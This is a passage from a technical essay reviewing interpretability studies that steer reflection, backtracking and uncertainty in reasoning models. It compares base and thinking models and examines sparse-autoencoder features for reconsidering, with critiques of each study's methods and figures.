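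One example labelled as backtracking comes from a riddle about something with cities but no houses. The model first considers a city without residential buildings, then writes "Wait" and suggests something that displays cities, which leads it to the answer, a map. The steering results don't show whether the extra backtracking included useful changes of approach like this one or whether the model wrote "Wait" and then carried on much as before.

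It is also unclear how specific the backtracking vector is. Its cosine similarity with the uncertainty vector was 0.68 in Llama-8B and 0.78 in Qwen-14B, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 that they are perpendicular. Both vectors have the same length and belong to the same layer, so adding the backtracking vector in Qwen-14B raises the projection on the uncertainty direction 78% as much as adding the uncertainty vector itself. Venhoff and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the separation when they call their vectors largely orthogonal and regard backtracking and uncertainty as fundamentally different mechanisms. To support that claim, they would need to show that the backtracking vector changes backtracking much more than it changes stated uncertainty, and the reverse for the uncertainty vector.

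The backtracking vector also resembles the one for deduction, with similarities of 0.56 and 0.70, although deduction usually means continuing with the current approach. All ten similarities reported for each model are positive. This would be very unlikely if the labelled passages covered whole traces and each token counted once, because differences from a common average must cancel out overall, so some vectors would point away from others. A plausible explanation is that the samples contain only the start of each passage and the token before it. Each vector would then include a shared component for beginning a new sentence. For example, the vectors (2, 3) and (0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.83 even if only the first entry relates to backtracking.

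To label uncertainty, Venhoff and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to mark where "the model is stating its own uncertainty". The abstract of another version of the paper similarly describes thinking models as "expressing their own uncertainty". But GPT-4o saw only the text. It labelled "Hmm, let's see" as uncertainty in one trace and "That might be a stretch, though" in another, and nobody checked whether the model was more likely to be wrong at those points. The resulting vector is therefore a direction for stated doubt, which may or may not track actual unreliability. Other researchers have approached that question by fitting directions to the model's confidence ratings.

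Example testing is a useful comparison because it doesn't involve self-doubt and often doesn't involve the first person. In the riddle, the model tries a dry riverbed as a river without water, then rejects it. A direction that makes a model try more cases is most naturally read as a behavioural mode. Venhoff and colleagues found this direction with the same procedure as the others, and could also use it to increase or decrease the behaviour. The procedure's success is therefore no particular reason to read the backtracking or uncertainty vector as self-attribution.

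Their appendix gives one full example of steering, using a vector for recalling facts. The model was asked for the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. After the researchers subtracted the vector, the model wrote a much shorter solution but counted 27 non-heart cards instead of 39. One example proves little, but it shows why steering experiments need to measure accuracy as well as behaviour.

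### Length and accuracy

Later studies usually steer "reflection", a broader category that includes rechecking a step as well as abandoning it. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took activations at the token just before "wait" (often a full stop) and compared them with activations at tokens of the same form that were not followed by reflection within the next 100 tokens. Because both groups contain similar tokens at similar places in a sentence, this comparison removes the shared sentence-start component that probably affects Venhoff and colleagues' vectors.

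However, the direction is built to separate places where the model is about to write "wait" from places where it isn't. Zhu and colleagues argue that it encodes more than surface cues because it differs substantially from the embedding of "wait". But the model uses that embedding to read the word, so the comparison is weak evidence of how strongly the direction makes the model write it. Vectors from science questions also worked on mathematics, which suggests the direction isn't purely mathematical. It could still be a word cue, since "wait" occurs in both subjects.

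Their steering formula scales the vector by how far the activation already points along it:

h_new = h + αv⟨h, v⟩

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the dot product. With v = (1, 0) and α = 1, the activation (0.5, 2) becomes (1, 2), while (−0.5, 2) becomes (−1, 2). A positive α amplifies the activation's existing component along v, so an activation that points away from reflection moves further away.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the distilled 7B model answered 92.7% correctly without steering and used 3,585 tokens on average. Suppressing reflection lowered accuracy to 91.2% and average length to 2,439 tokens. Strengthening it raised accuracy to 93.5% and average length to 8,959 tokens, two and a half times the unsteered length. Zhu and colleagues write that suppression often cuts length by more than half, but the reductions in their table range from 11% to 32%.

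They also tried appending the word "wait" when the model was about to finish. This gave 93.1% on MATH-500 with 7,111 tokens, close to the result of strengthening the direction. Steering did better on the harder AIME problems, scoring 58.2% against 54.5% for the added word. The direction may do something that a single "wait" doesn't, but the gap could also be because the word was added at less useful points.

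Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, divided traces into steps at blank lines and classified a step as reflection if it contained phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me check". They averaged the outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts, rather than the residual stream, at the first token of each step. They steered only at the start of each new step, in all but the first and last six layers. The table shows their results on MATH-500. To suppress reflection, they subtracted 0.96 times the average difference between reflection and other steps, and to strengthen it, they added 0.48 times that difference.

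| Model | Suppressed | No steering | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 82.1%, 2,738 tokens | 86.0%, 4,001 tokens | 86.9%, 6,018 tokens |
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 89.2%, 2,247 tokens | 91.4%, 3,315 tokens | 91.9%, 5,789 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 92.7%, 2,993 tokens | 93.1%, 3,786 tokens | 93.1%, 5,029 tokens |

At each layer, the change is close to the natural size of the difference, although changes in many layers can add up. The results are therefore better evidence that the models normally rely on the direction than results from a much longer vector would be. The QwQ-32B results also extend the evidence beyond distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues had left open whether their findings would apply to models trained by reinforcement learning, and named QwQ as an example.

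Yan and colleagues conclude that much of the reflection is redundant, especially in stronger models. In a sample trace from their appendix, for example, the model works out that a farmer earns $18 a day from duck eggs, writes "Wait", repeats the same steps and gets $18 again. A direction that mostly produced such passages could be a word cue or a behavioural mode, but it could also be a sensitive error signal with many false alarms.

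The smaller Llama model did lose accuracy when the researchers suppressed reflection. Its accuracy on high-school computer science questions fell from 87.3% to 79.6%. On MATH-500, accuracy fell by 3.2 points on easy problems and 6.8 points on medium ones, though there were only 41 medium problems. It hardly changed on hard problems, going from 12.5% to 12.3%. Rechecking seems to help most when the model has a reasonable chance of getting the answer right but is not certain to.

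Yan and colleagues also tested whether the direction tracks uncertainty. They projected the activations at the end of each trace onto every layer's reflection direction, then trained a classifier on these projections to predict whether the answer was correct. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The scores were 0.85 for Qwen-14B and 0.77 for Llama-8B, compared with 0.72 and 0.74 for a classifier using the final layer's activation. For QwQ-32B the score was only 0.56.

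This is some evidence that the distilled models carry a signal about the reasoning, but very little evidence that QwQ does. The classifier could combine dozens of projections in whatever way predicted correctness best, so a high score doesn't mean that more reflection along the steering direction corresponds to more doubt. Harder problems also lead to more reflection and more wrong answers, and the model may be detecting how hard a problem is from its text.

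A second measurement, which does not use the classifier, is the entropy (spread) of the model's next-token probabilities. It averaged 0.73 in steps just before reflection and 0.60 in other steps, a modest difference of 0.38 standard deviations. Unlike the difficulty of the text, entropy always describes the model itself. The result links entropy to reflection but does not show that the direction carries the information.

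Some methods shorten reasoning without targeting reflection. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts long solutions with concise ones. *Steer2Edit* (2026) describes a version in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote a model's longest correct answers concisely, and the vector was the difference in activations at the final token. A formula then limited the steering strength so that the output distribution would change only slightly. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, this limit was so low that neither length nor accuracy changed appreciably. Even a version that did shorten solutions would provide less evidence about reconsidering than the studies of reflection do, because a model can shorten a solution simply by wording it more briefly.

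### Whose reconsidering is in the data

Venhoff and colleagues labelled backtracking only in a model's own traces, which are written in the voice of someone thinking aloud. All their positive examples therefore contain both the behaviour and the first-person voice. None of them describes another person changing approach, such as a character working at a blackboard, or quotes someone else doing so.

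If backtracking sentences contain "I" or "let me" more often than other sentences, part of the direction may encode those words. Yan and colleagues use "Let me check" to define reflection, so their label includes a first-person pronoun. If the first person is equally common throughout the trace, it cancels in the subtraction. The direction could then increase first-person doubt simply because the surrounding text is already in the first person.

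Changing the marker word doesn't solve this. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) repeats an analysis based on "Wait" with 371 passages based on "Hmm", and steering again makes reflection words more or less likely. So the effect isn't tied to one word, but both words belong to the same way of thinking aloud.

Reflective and non-reflective samples differ in more than reflection, including in their prompts and lengths. To reduce the effect of these differences, *Reflection Steering* (2026) removes the direction's component along the average activation of both groups combined, which it treats as general reasoning. The paper claims only that this removes one measured source of mixing.

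*Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, by Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), comes closest to testing models on another person's reasoning. They gave mathematics problems, each followed by a flawed solution from another source, to two small models not specially trained for long reasoning, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma3-4B. After each solution they added a single word or symbol. Qwen answered 39.7% of the problems correctly on average with "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Check", 29.5% with neutral symbols, and 5.1% with words such as "Answer" that prompt an immediate result.

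Chang and colleagues computed directions from the differences between these conditions at the appended token. Steering towards reflection generally raised accuracy, but less than writing an explicit cue did. Suppressing reflection had a larger effect than strengthening it. They measured accuracy but not length. The contrasted activations belong to different words, such as "Wait" and "Answer", so these directions too may simply encode which word was appended.

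The study does not test whether the model distinguishes itself from others, even though the errors came from elsewhere. In the example given, the flawed solution opens with "Let's solve this step by step" and the model continues it. That prompt does not attribute the solution to another author, and the study has no matching condition with the model's own errors. If the same direction controlled reflection in both conditions, that would suggest that it represents reconsidering regardless of who produced the reasoning.

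None of these studies included a control in which the model describes or quotes someone else reconsidering. A simple first test would be to add the backtracking vector from ordinary reasoning traces while the model writes a story in which a character solves a problem aloud. If the character changed approach more often with the vector added, the direction would not be specific to the model's own reconsidering. If not, the result would be harder to interpret, because the direction might depend on the format of a reasoning trace rather than on who is reasoning.

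## Comparing reasoning models with the base models they were trained from

A thinking model's backtracking direction could come from the training that made it a thinking model, or the base model could already have had it. A base model learns to predict text by many authors, including students and detectives who change their minds. If it already had the direction, the direction more plausibly represents reconsidering by whoever is writing than by the thinking model in particular.

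### A direction from before the backtracking starts

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied one pair of models, the base model Llama-3.1-8B and the thinking model that DeepSeek made from it by distillation. The thinking model wrote 300 reasoning traces, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked. Ward, Lin and colleagues then computed a difference of means, the same method used for the 2025 behaviour vectors.

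Ward and colleagues made two changes to that method. First, they took activations from tokens before the backtracking sentence. At layer 10, vectors from about 13 to 8 tokens before it steered best, and better than vectors with no offset. This window usually covers the beginning of the previous sentence. In the trace "So the ant needs at least four edges to reach the far corner. Wait, that can't be right," for example, it covers roughly "the ant needs at least four".

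The earlier window keeps the word "Wait" out of the activations. Ward and colleagues also take the timing as a sign that the direction helps determine whether the model backtracks, but the causal evidence comes from steering. Timing alone is weak evidence because the previous sentence may contain anything that tends to come before backtracking, such as a proposed answer.

Second, they ran both models over the same traces and computed one vector from each model's activations. The base model's vector therefore captures how its activations differ shortly before backtracking in text it did not write.

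The two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the resemblance isn't chance. But directions for other things, such as topics or punctuation, probably carry over too, because the thinking model is the base model with adjusted weights. Ward and colleagues don't report the similarity for any of these, so we can't tell whether training preserved the backtracking direction unusually well.

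### The same direction with different effects

Ward and colleagues then added each vector to each model's activations as it generated text. Both vectors made the thinking model produce "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and the vector derived from the base model worked about as well as the one derived from the thinking model. The base model never backtracked, even with the thinking model's vector.

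The same direction can have different effects in the base and thinking models if their later layers respond to it differently. Suppose a vector v changes the score for "Wait" by w · v, where w summarises how the later layers respond. Let v = (2, 0). If w = (0, 1) in the base model, the score doesn't change. If further training has changed w to (0.8, 1), the same vector raises the score by 1.6. Ward and colleagues call this repurposing, meaning that the base model already represents some concept and the thinking model has learned to use it for backtracking.

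Another possible explanation for the base model's failure to backtrack is its writing style. Base models often answer questions in the style of a textbook, where "Wait" hardly ever occurs, so steering that is strong enough in a chatty reasoning trace may be too weak there. Zhu and colleagues found that pretrained models reflected spontaneously in only about 0.6% of cases on MATH-500, although their activations already separated reflective from non-reflective states. Pretrained models can also recheck their work when given the first word. In an example from *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters gets a question about a Python function wrong. Given its own wrong reasoning followed by "Wait," it continues, "I think I got it wrong." Steering the base model while it continues a half-finished reasoning trace would help to separate the two explanations.

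It is also uncertain how much of the thinking model's extra use of "Wait" is backtracking, because the main measure only counts keywords. GPT-4o labelled 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking without steering, and 48% at the highest steering strength in this comparison. Ward and colleagues read sentences themselves and judged about 83% of those with a keyword to be backtracking. Their figure is higher partly because GPT-4o had labelled some genuine backtracking as uncertainty. They don't report this figure separately for each steering strength, and they didn't measure whether steering changed the accuracy of the answers.

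### Word scores, random noise and false alarms

Using the logit lens, Ward and colleagues found that the layer 10 vector derived from the base model does not directly promote "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers do, but they steer less well. This is evidence against the simplest word-cue explanation, in which the vector promotes these words directly, but it could still promote them through its effect on later layers.

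They also compared the backtracking vector with five other interventions: adding the mean activation, adding random noise, scaling up the existing activation, and adding the vectors for deduction and for setting up the problem. The backtracking vector raised the frequency of "Wait" far more than any of them. The comparison with deduction is the most informative, because the 2025 behaviour vectors for deduction and backtracking in the same thinking model pointed in fairly similar directions.

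Random noise also had an effect, which Ward and colleagues describe as small in a post about the work. By their informal reading, the model backtracked more often while its output stayed coherent. Perhaps a thinking model tends to write "Wait" when something disturbs its activations. If so, part of any steering vector's effect would come from the disturbance rather than from what the vector represents.

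Alternatively, the noise may make the model's computation worse, and the model may detect this. That would be a signal about this model's reasoning in particular, because the noise exists only in its activations. A third possibility is that the noise causes mistakes in the text, which the model then detects as it would in anyone's text. A researcher could separate the last two possibilities by adding noise for a few tokens while holding the text fixed, and checking whether "Wait" becomes more likely before any mistake appears. Ward and colleagues left the effect for future work.

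Ward and colleagues found that in unsteered traces the direction is active across most contexts, rather than only just before backtracking. In a trace about an ant walking along the edges of a cube, for example, the projection is positive at many tokens where the model is setting up the problem. They also found backtracking where the direction was absent. They suggest that the direction may be one of several cues the model combines.

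A direction can cause backtracking and still predict it poorly. Suppose the model backtracks whenever three cues add up to more than 5. The first cue is the activation of this direction, which is 2 at most tokens, and the other two are usually 1 each. The total is then 4, so the model doesn't backtrack even though the direction is active. Where the first cue is 0 and the others rise to 3 each, the total is 6 and the model backtracks without the direction. At a typical token, adding 1 to the first cue brings the total only to 5, which changes nothing, but adding 4 brings it to 8 and the model backtracks. This fits the finding that steering worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones.

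It remains unclear what the direction represents in either model. Ward and colleagues tested whether it represents something like uncertainty, but their results were inconclusive. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) later found directions for confidence that change how often models backtrack.

### Rebuilding a thinking model from its base

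Ward and colleagues took a vector from the base model and used it in the thinking model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) instead steered a base model until it performed like the thinking model. They published the first version of their paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, in October 2025 and a much revised one at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

They first sort the thinking model's sentences into categories. To do this, they average the activations over each sentence and train an SAE on the averages. The SAEs they settled on have only 5, 10 or 15 features, compared with thousands in a typical SAE, and at most three are active per sentence, so each feature works as a cluster of similar sentences. The language model o4-mini then reads examples from each cluster and names it.

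The clusters seem fairly stable. When the researchers retrained one SAE with five different random seeds, 93% of its features had a close match in the other runs, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs. The labels o4-mini gave the clusters are less certain. A person who labelled fifteen clusters without seeing o4-mini's labels agreed with it fully on eight and partly on six. Where they differed, the person tended to name the subject matter ("Calculate physical properties") and o4-mini a mental operation ("Applying Known Formulas"), so some of the "reasoning mechanisms" may partly be topics.

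Next comes a steering vector for each category. The base model reads the thinking model's traces, and the researchers note every token that differs from the base model's top prediction. The SAE assigns each of these positions to a category. Training then adjusts the category's vector V so that adding it makes the thinking model's actual next token more likely. A small network also learns how strongly to steer, given the base model's current activation h and the category c:

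h_new = h + α(h, c) × V_c

For Llama-8B, fifteen such vectors contain about 61,000 parameters and the network about two million, compared with eight billion in the model. Because these additions are so small, the researchers treat a successful vector as evidence that the base model already had the mechanism. This is reasonable, but the vectors were trained to produce their effect, so they may work through pathways that are normally dormant.

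The final step is the hybrid model. The base model writes the answer, while the thinking model reads the text written so far. If the thinking model's activations indicate that a category should come next, the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model produces the next token. The score is the share of the gap between the two models that the hybrid closes:

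recovery = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

In the first version, the base model Qwen2.5-32B answered 63.4% of MATH-500 correctly and the thinking model QwQ-32B answered 86.4%. The hybrid reached 84.4%, closing 91% of the 23-point gap while steering 12% of the tokens.

### From a general claim to one about reinforcement learning

From results like this, Venhoff and colleagues concluded in the first version of their paper that models acquire most of their reasoning mechanisms in pretraining and that later training teaches them when to use these mechanisms. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), repeats the conclusion in general terms. But four of the five thinking models in Venhoff and colleagues' first version were distilled, so the claim that reinforcement learning teaches models when to use these mechanisms depended on QwQ-32B alone.

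The ICML version adds four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, bringing the number of model pairs to nine. These models have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and their developers trained them by reinforcement learning without distillation. According to the final abstract of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, hybrids recovered roughly 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and only 11% for distilled models. The category vectors also fitted the thinking model's text far better when the categories came from models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues now conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation installs new ones. An earlier abstract listed QwQ-32B as trained by reinforcement learning, but the final one classes it as mixed.

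The title's claim therefore no longer covers distilled models, although some of them had seemed to support it. In the first version, the hybrids for the distilled Qwen-14B and Qwen-32B recovered 58% and 57% of the gap on MATH-500, while the hybrid for Llama-8B, the pair that Ward and colleagues studied, recovered 3.5%.

A likely reason for the change is that the first version also used a general "bias vector", trained on randomly chosen traces to capture what reasoning traces have in common, such as the use of the first person. In the experiment with QwQ-32B, this vector alone raised the base model's accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8%, closing 58% of the gap. Choosing categories at random gave 77.8%, and replacing the category vectors with random ones gave 77.2%. Using the right vectors at the right moments therefore accounted for only about 7 of the 21 points gained. Most of the improvement came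 from making the base model write more like a thinking model in general.

The final version trains only the category vectors and the network that sets their strength, and it prompts the base model with only the question. This makes it a better test of the claim about mechanisms. It also suggests that the first person is part of a style that helps a model solve problems, whether or not the model represents a speaker.

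### Where the doubt categories appear

The categories don't support reading the 76% figure as evidence that base models already have a backtracking mechanism and that reinforcement learning teaches them when to use it. The table lists the categories that concern doubt or rechecking, using the names that o4-mini gave them.

| Thinking model | Training | Categories for doubt or rechecking |
|---|---|---|
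| Open-Reasoner-Zero, all four sizes | Reinforcement learning | None |
| R1-distilled Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | Acknowledging Uncertainty; Reevaluation Signals; Validating reasoning steps |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | Distillation | Expressing Uncertainty; Self-Checking; Result Confirmation |
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B | Distillation | Metacognitive Markers |
| R1-distilled Qwen-32B | Distillation | Expressing Uncertainty; Verifying Intermediate Results |
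| QwQ-32B | Both | Meta-Cognitive Check-ins |

In the Open-Reasoner-Zero models, the categories mostly cover calculating, planning steps, recalling formulas and stating answers. The category closest to doubt is in the largest model and covers weighing candidate answers, in sentences such as "But this scenario is less likely". The high recovery in these models is therefore evidence about calculating and planning, while backtracking and stated doubt have their own categories in the group of models where recovery was low.

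A model can still show a behaviour that has no category of its own. In one example, the hybrid for the largest Open-Reasoner-Zero model has to find the largest possible value of a sum. It first gets 1, then writes that this "seems to be an underestimation", tries specific numbers and gets the correct answer, 17. The unsteered base model got the problem wrong. The categories that triggered steering were ones like "Performing Calculations" and "Problem Decomposition", so the base model rechecked a result without a vector for rechecking. However, this is only one example, and the researchers chose it.

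The low recovery for distilled models could also have causes other than new mechanisms. A distilled model that copies R1's conversational style differs from its base model at many tokens that have little to do with solving the problem, and much of the category vectors' effect may fall on those tokens. The researchers also cut off each training trace at 2,048 tokens. Distilled models often write more than that, so the training data probably lacks the later parts of many traces, where a model often checks its answer.

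The groups are also not matched. All four models trained by reinforcement learning come from one family, and all four distilled models had the same teacher. The test questions are all mathematical.

### What the thinking model contributes

The hybrid's main limitation is that it contains a complete thinking model, which processes every token and determines when to steer. Suppose the base model has written "17 × 24 = 398". If the thinking model's activations reflect the error, they can trigger the self-checking vector, and the base model only has to write a suitable sentence and redo the multiplication. This shows that the base model can carry out a check, but not that it can detect when one is needed.

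In the first version, the thinking model could influence what the text said as well as when to steer. The hybrid tried several steering strengths at each steered position and kept the resulting token to which the thinking model assigned the highest probability. In the final version, the small network sets the strength from the base model's own activation, so the thinking model no longer influences the text in this way.

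The thinking model's contribution can be large even when few tokens are steered, if the decisions made at those tokens determine whether a solution succeeds. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) compared the next-token probabilities of base and reasoning models. For Qwen3-0.6B, about 8% of the output tokens accounted for most of the notable disagreement. Tokens related to planning were 17 times more likely in the reasoning model's answers than in the base model's.

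This also helps reconcile the two studies. Ward and colleagues found an existing direction in a distilled model, whereas the ICML paper concludes that distillation adds new mechanisms. Both can be true if the direction was already in Llama-3.1-8B and distillation added the mechanism that responds to it. That would also explain why the base model doesn't backtrack when steered.

### Whether an older direction can come to be about the model

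Ward and colleagues' results support a fairly direct argument against self-attribution. Llama-3.1-8B had the direction before DeepSeek trained it on reasoning traces. The researchers computed the vector while the base model read text it had not written, so the vector tracks something in another writer's reasoning. This vector makes the thinking model backtrack about as well as a vector computed from the thinking model itself. The trigger for backtracking therefore doesn't need to contain anything specific to the thinking model.

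The cosine of 0.74 between the two vectors means that distillation may have added a component. If both vectors have length one, the part of the thinking model's vector that is perpendicular to the base model's has length √(1 − 0.74²), or about 0.67. That part could contain a marker of ownership. But the base-derived vector works without it, so effective steering would not depend on such a marker.

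A harder problem for the argument is that a quantity can respond to someone else's text and still concern the model reading it. If the direction tracks something like the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, it concerned the model in Recanati's sense from the start. The tests for uncertainty were inconclusive, so this remains possible.

The other reply is that content may depend on how later training uses a direction. Suppose a factory bell rings when steam pressure is high anywhere in the building, and an engineer later wires it to shut off one boiler. The bell now also has the function of stopping that boiler. The contrast between Ward and colleagues' two models is good evidence for a change of this kind, because only the thinking model responds to the direction by going back over its own trace. In Millikan's terms, the direction has gained a directive aspect that applies to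 the model's own reasoning.

A direction can gain a new use without its descriptive aspect becoming narrower. Evidence of narrowing would be that the direction is now more active for the model's own faulty reasoning than for someone else's. Ward and colleagues used only traces from the thinking model, so their results don't test this.

On Millikan's theory, what the direction represents also depends on why training kept its new use. In the distilled Llama model, responding to the direction would have helped to predict where R1 changes course. The model never trained on its own attempts, so it gained nothing by distinguishing its own errors from R1's. The reply that appeals to the direction's use is therefore weak for this model, the only one in which researchers have shown that the direction was repurposed.

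The reply would be stronger for a model trained by reinforcement learning, because it trains on its own attempts. The hybrid experiment gives some support to both sides. If the base model already had the mechanisms, they did not come from training on the model's own reasoning, which supports the argument from pre-existing directions. But reinforcement learning did teach the model when to use them, and any content about the model's own reasoning would most likely be in whatever determines that timing. The hybrid takes that part from the thinking model, and what it represents was not examined in the experiment.

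The low recovery for distilled models also weakens the argument from pre-existing directions, because a new mechanism doesn't have to inherit its content from the base model. The new content might still not be about the distilled model itself, since a mechanism that imitates R1's expressions of doubt would also be new.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* separates a model's reflection on its own reasoning from its reflection on reasoning from another source, and measures how the ability to reflect develops during pretraining. A more direct test would use this distinction to compare the base model with the thinking model, measuring the projection on Ward and colleagues' direction at matched errors of both kinds. Suppose the base model's average projection is 1.2 for both kinds, while the thinking model's is 2.0 for its own errors and 1.2 for another source's. The difference has grown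 from 0 to 0.8, which would mean that later training made a general direction more specific to the model's own reasoning. If the thinking model's average were instead 2.0 for both, training would have made the direction more active but no more specific.

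## Sparse-autoencoder features for reflection and the tests that challenge them

Because sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without labels, they might reveal a representation of reconsidering that nobody had thought to define. But researchers have mostly identified reflection features by their association with words like "wait" or with passages containing such words. Ma and colleagues object that features chosen this way may represent only the words.

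### Choosing features by the words around them

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B model. Half of the training text was chat conversations and half was R1's reasoning traces. About 85 features are active on a typical token. The SAE explains 68.5% of the variance in the activations according to the preprint and 84.2% according to the conference version (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), although the steering results in the two versions are identical.

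To find features related to reasoning, they looked for words that are much more common in R1's traces than in ordinary written solutions to the same problems. They removed words that are frequent in books and chose ten from the rest, relying partly on their own reading of traces and partly on linguistic research into how people explore ideas by talking to each other.

They then gave every feature a ReasonScore:

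ReasonScore = s_near × H^0.7 − s_far

Here s_near is the feature's share of all feature activation from two tokens before to three tokens after any of the ten words, and s_far is its share everywhere else. H is an entropy that ranges from 0, if the feature is active around only one of the ten words, to 1, if equally active around all of them.

Suppose two features each have a share of 1% near the words and 0.2% elsewhere. If the first is equally active around all ten words, its score is 0.01 − 0.002 = 0.008. If the second is active around only one word, H is 0 and its score is −0.002. ReasonScore therefore excludes a feature that detects only the word "wait", but not one that detects hesitant language in general. It also doesn't exclude a feature for the comma after an opening word like "wait", because the window includes the next few tokens.

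Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46, which they sorted into uncertainty, exploration and reflection. Each kept feature had to be active where the concept reliably appeared, occur in various reasoning tasks, and favour output tokens related to reasoning. Because the last condition selects features that directly promote reasoning words, strengthening them should make the text sound more reflective.

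### What steering did to length and accuracy

Galichin and colleagues steered the model by adding a feature's direction, multiplied by twice the feature's maximum activation on R1's traces. They first tried all 46 features on MATH-500. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 left it unchanged or lowered it by up to two points, and the other eight lowered it by up to four. They then tested the nine that raised accuracy, and one that made answers much shorter, on three benchmarks. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy based on a majority vote among four answers. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

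| Strengthened feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3%, 12,400 tokens | 93.2%, 3,900 tokens | 50.0%, 7,900 tokens |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7%, 14,700 tokens | 95.4%, 4,100 tokens | 52.0%, 8,500 tokens |
| 16778 | 56.7%, 14,100 tokens | 94.0%, 4,700 tokens | 51.0%, 9,000 tokens |
| 25953 (exploration) | 60.0%, 12,800 tokens | 94.2%, 4,200 tokens | 53.0%, 8,100 tokens |
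| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7%, 12,000 tokens | 95.0%, 3,600 tokens | 53.0%, 7,500 tokens |
| 3942 | 56.7%, 11,100 tokens | 93.0%, 3,400 tokens | 46.5%, 6,700 tokens |

The abstract reports a 2.2% improvement together with 20.5% longer traces, but these MATH-500 results come from different features. Feature 4395 raised the score by 2.2 points and lengthened traces by about 5%, while feature 16778 raised it by 0.8 points and lengthened traces by 20.5%.

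The gains are also less certain than they look. Nine of the features were chosen for the test because they had done well on MATH-500, so some of their advantage on that benchmark is probably luck. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain, 13.4 points, is a difference of four problems. The table compares each feature only with no steering. Steering with random features at the same strength would show how much of the change is specific to reasoning features.

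Strengthening the uncertainty feature shortened the traces on all three benchmarks, although a model that doubts itself more would be expected to write more. The feature is active where the text sounds uncertain, but the earlier work on Gemma 2 found that the text on which a feature is active is a weak guide to its effect when amplified. Neither the shorter traces nor the activity on uncertain text shows that the feature represents the model's own uncertainty.

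### Whether base models have these features

Galichin and colleagues also checked whether the features exist before reasoning training. They trained an SAE on activations from the base model Llama-3.1-8B on web text, then continued training it with a different model, different text or both. They counted a feature as present if the resulting SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

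With web text, none of the 46 features was present in either the base model or the thinking model. When the base model was kept and the text was switched to reasoning traces, 4% appeared. When both the model and the text were switched, 60% or 51% appeared, depending on which was switched first. The researchers conclude that the features emerge only with reasoning training.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Ward and colleagues that the same base model already has a direction for backtracking. The threshold may explain the conflict, because the vectors that Ward and colleagues computed from the two models had a similarity of 0.74, and a slightly lower similarity would have made their direction "absent" by this rule. The SAEs with both changes also had two rounds of further training, while those with one change had only one. And an SAE can represent a direction as a combination of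 several features, none of which closely resembles it. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss features, and even with both changes it missed at least 40% of the features they were looking for.

The result for web text is some evidence against the simplest word-cue explanation. People also hesitate and change their minds in web text, so a feature for hesitant words in general should have been useful there. The absence of such a feature suggests that the 46 features depend on something more particular to reasoning traces, which could be either the reasoning or the traces' unusual style.

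### Features that are active before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, chose features by their effect on the next word instead of by the words around them. They studied the distilled Llama-8B model and its base model using crosscoders, a kind of SAE that reads the activations of two models on the same text. A crosscoder computes one list of feature activations for both models but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction is (2, 0) in the thinking model and close to (0, 0) in the base model, the feature belongs almost entirely to the thinking model.

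They then used attribution to estimate each feature's effect on "wait". Such attribution is usually a linear estimate like the one in attribution patching, but with the sign kept to separate features that promote the word from those that suppress it.

Troitskii and colleagues found a small set of such features, examined the text where they were most active and intervened on them. Many of the features led to recognisable patterns of reasoning, including starting over, recalling prior knowledge, expressing uncertainty and double-checking.

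This variety is hard to explain if the features are only cues for a word. Two features that did nothing except raise the probability of "wait" should lead to much the same text, namely whatever usually follows "wait". If one makes the model start again and another makes it recall a fact, they probably also carry information about what to do next, which fits a behavioural mode better. A feature that is active before "wait" also can't be detecting that word, although it could be detecting an earlier token, such as the full stop after a proposed answer.

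The selection still depends on a single word, "wait". It could miss a feature that makes the model reconsider by writing "Let me redo that", because such a feature might not affect the probability of "wait".

### Features of whole steps

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, argue that reasoning behaviours are too fluid to define word by word. They split the distilled Qwen-1.5B model's traces into steps at line breaks and took the activation at each line break as a summary of the step. They then trained an SAE with 2,048 features on these activations from the model's answers to 500 mathematics problems.

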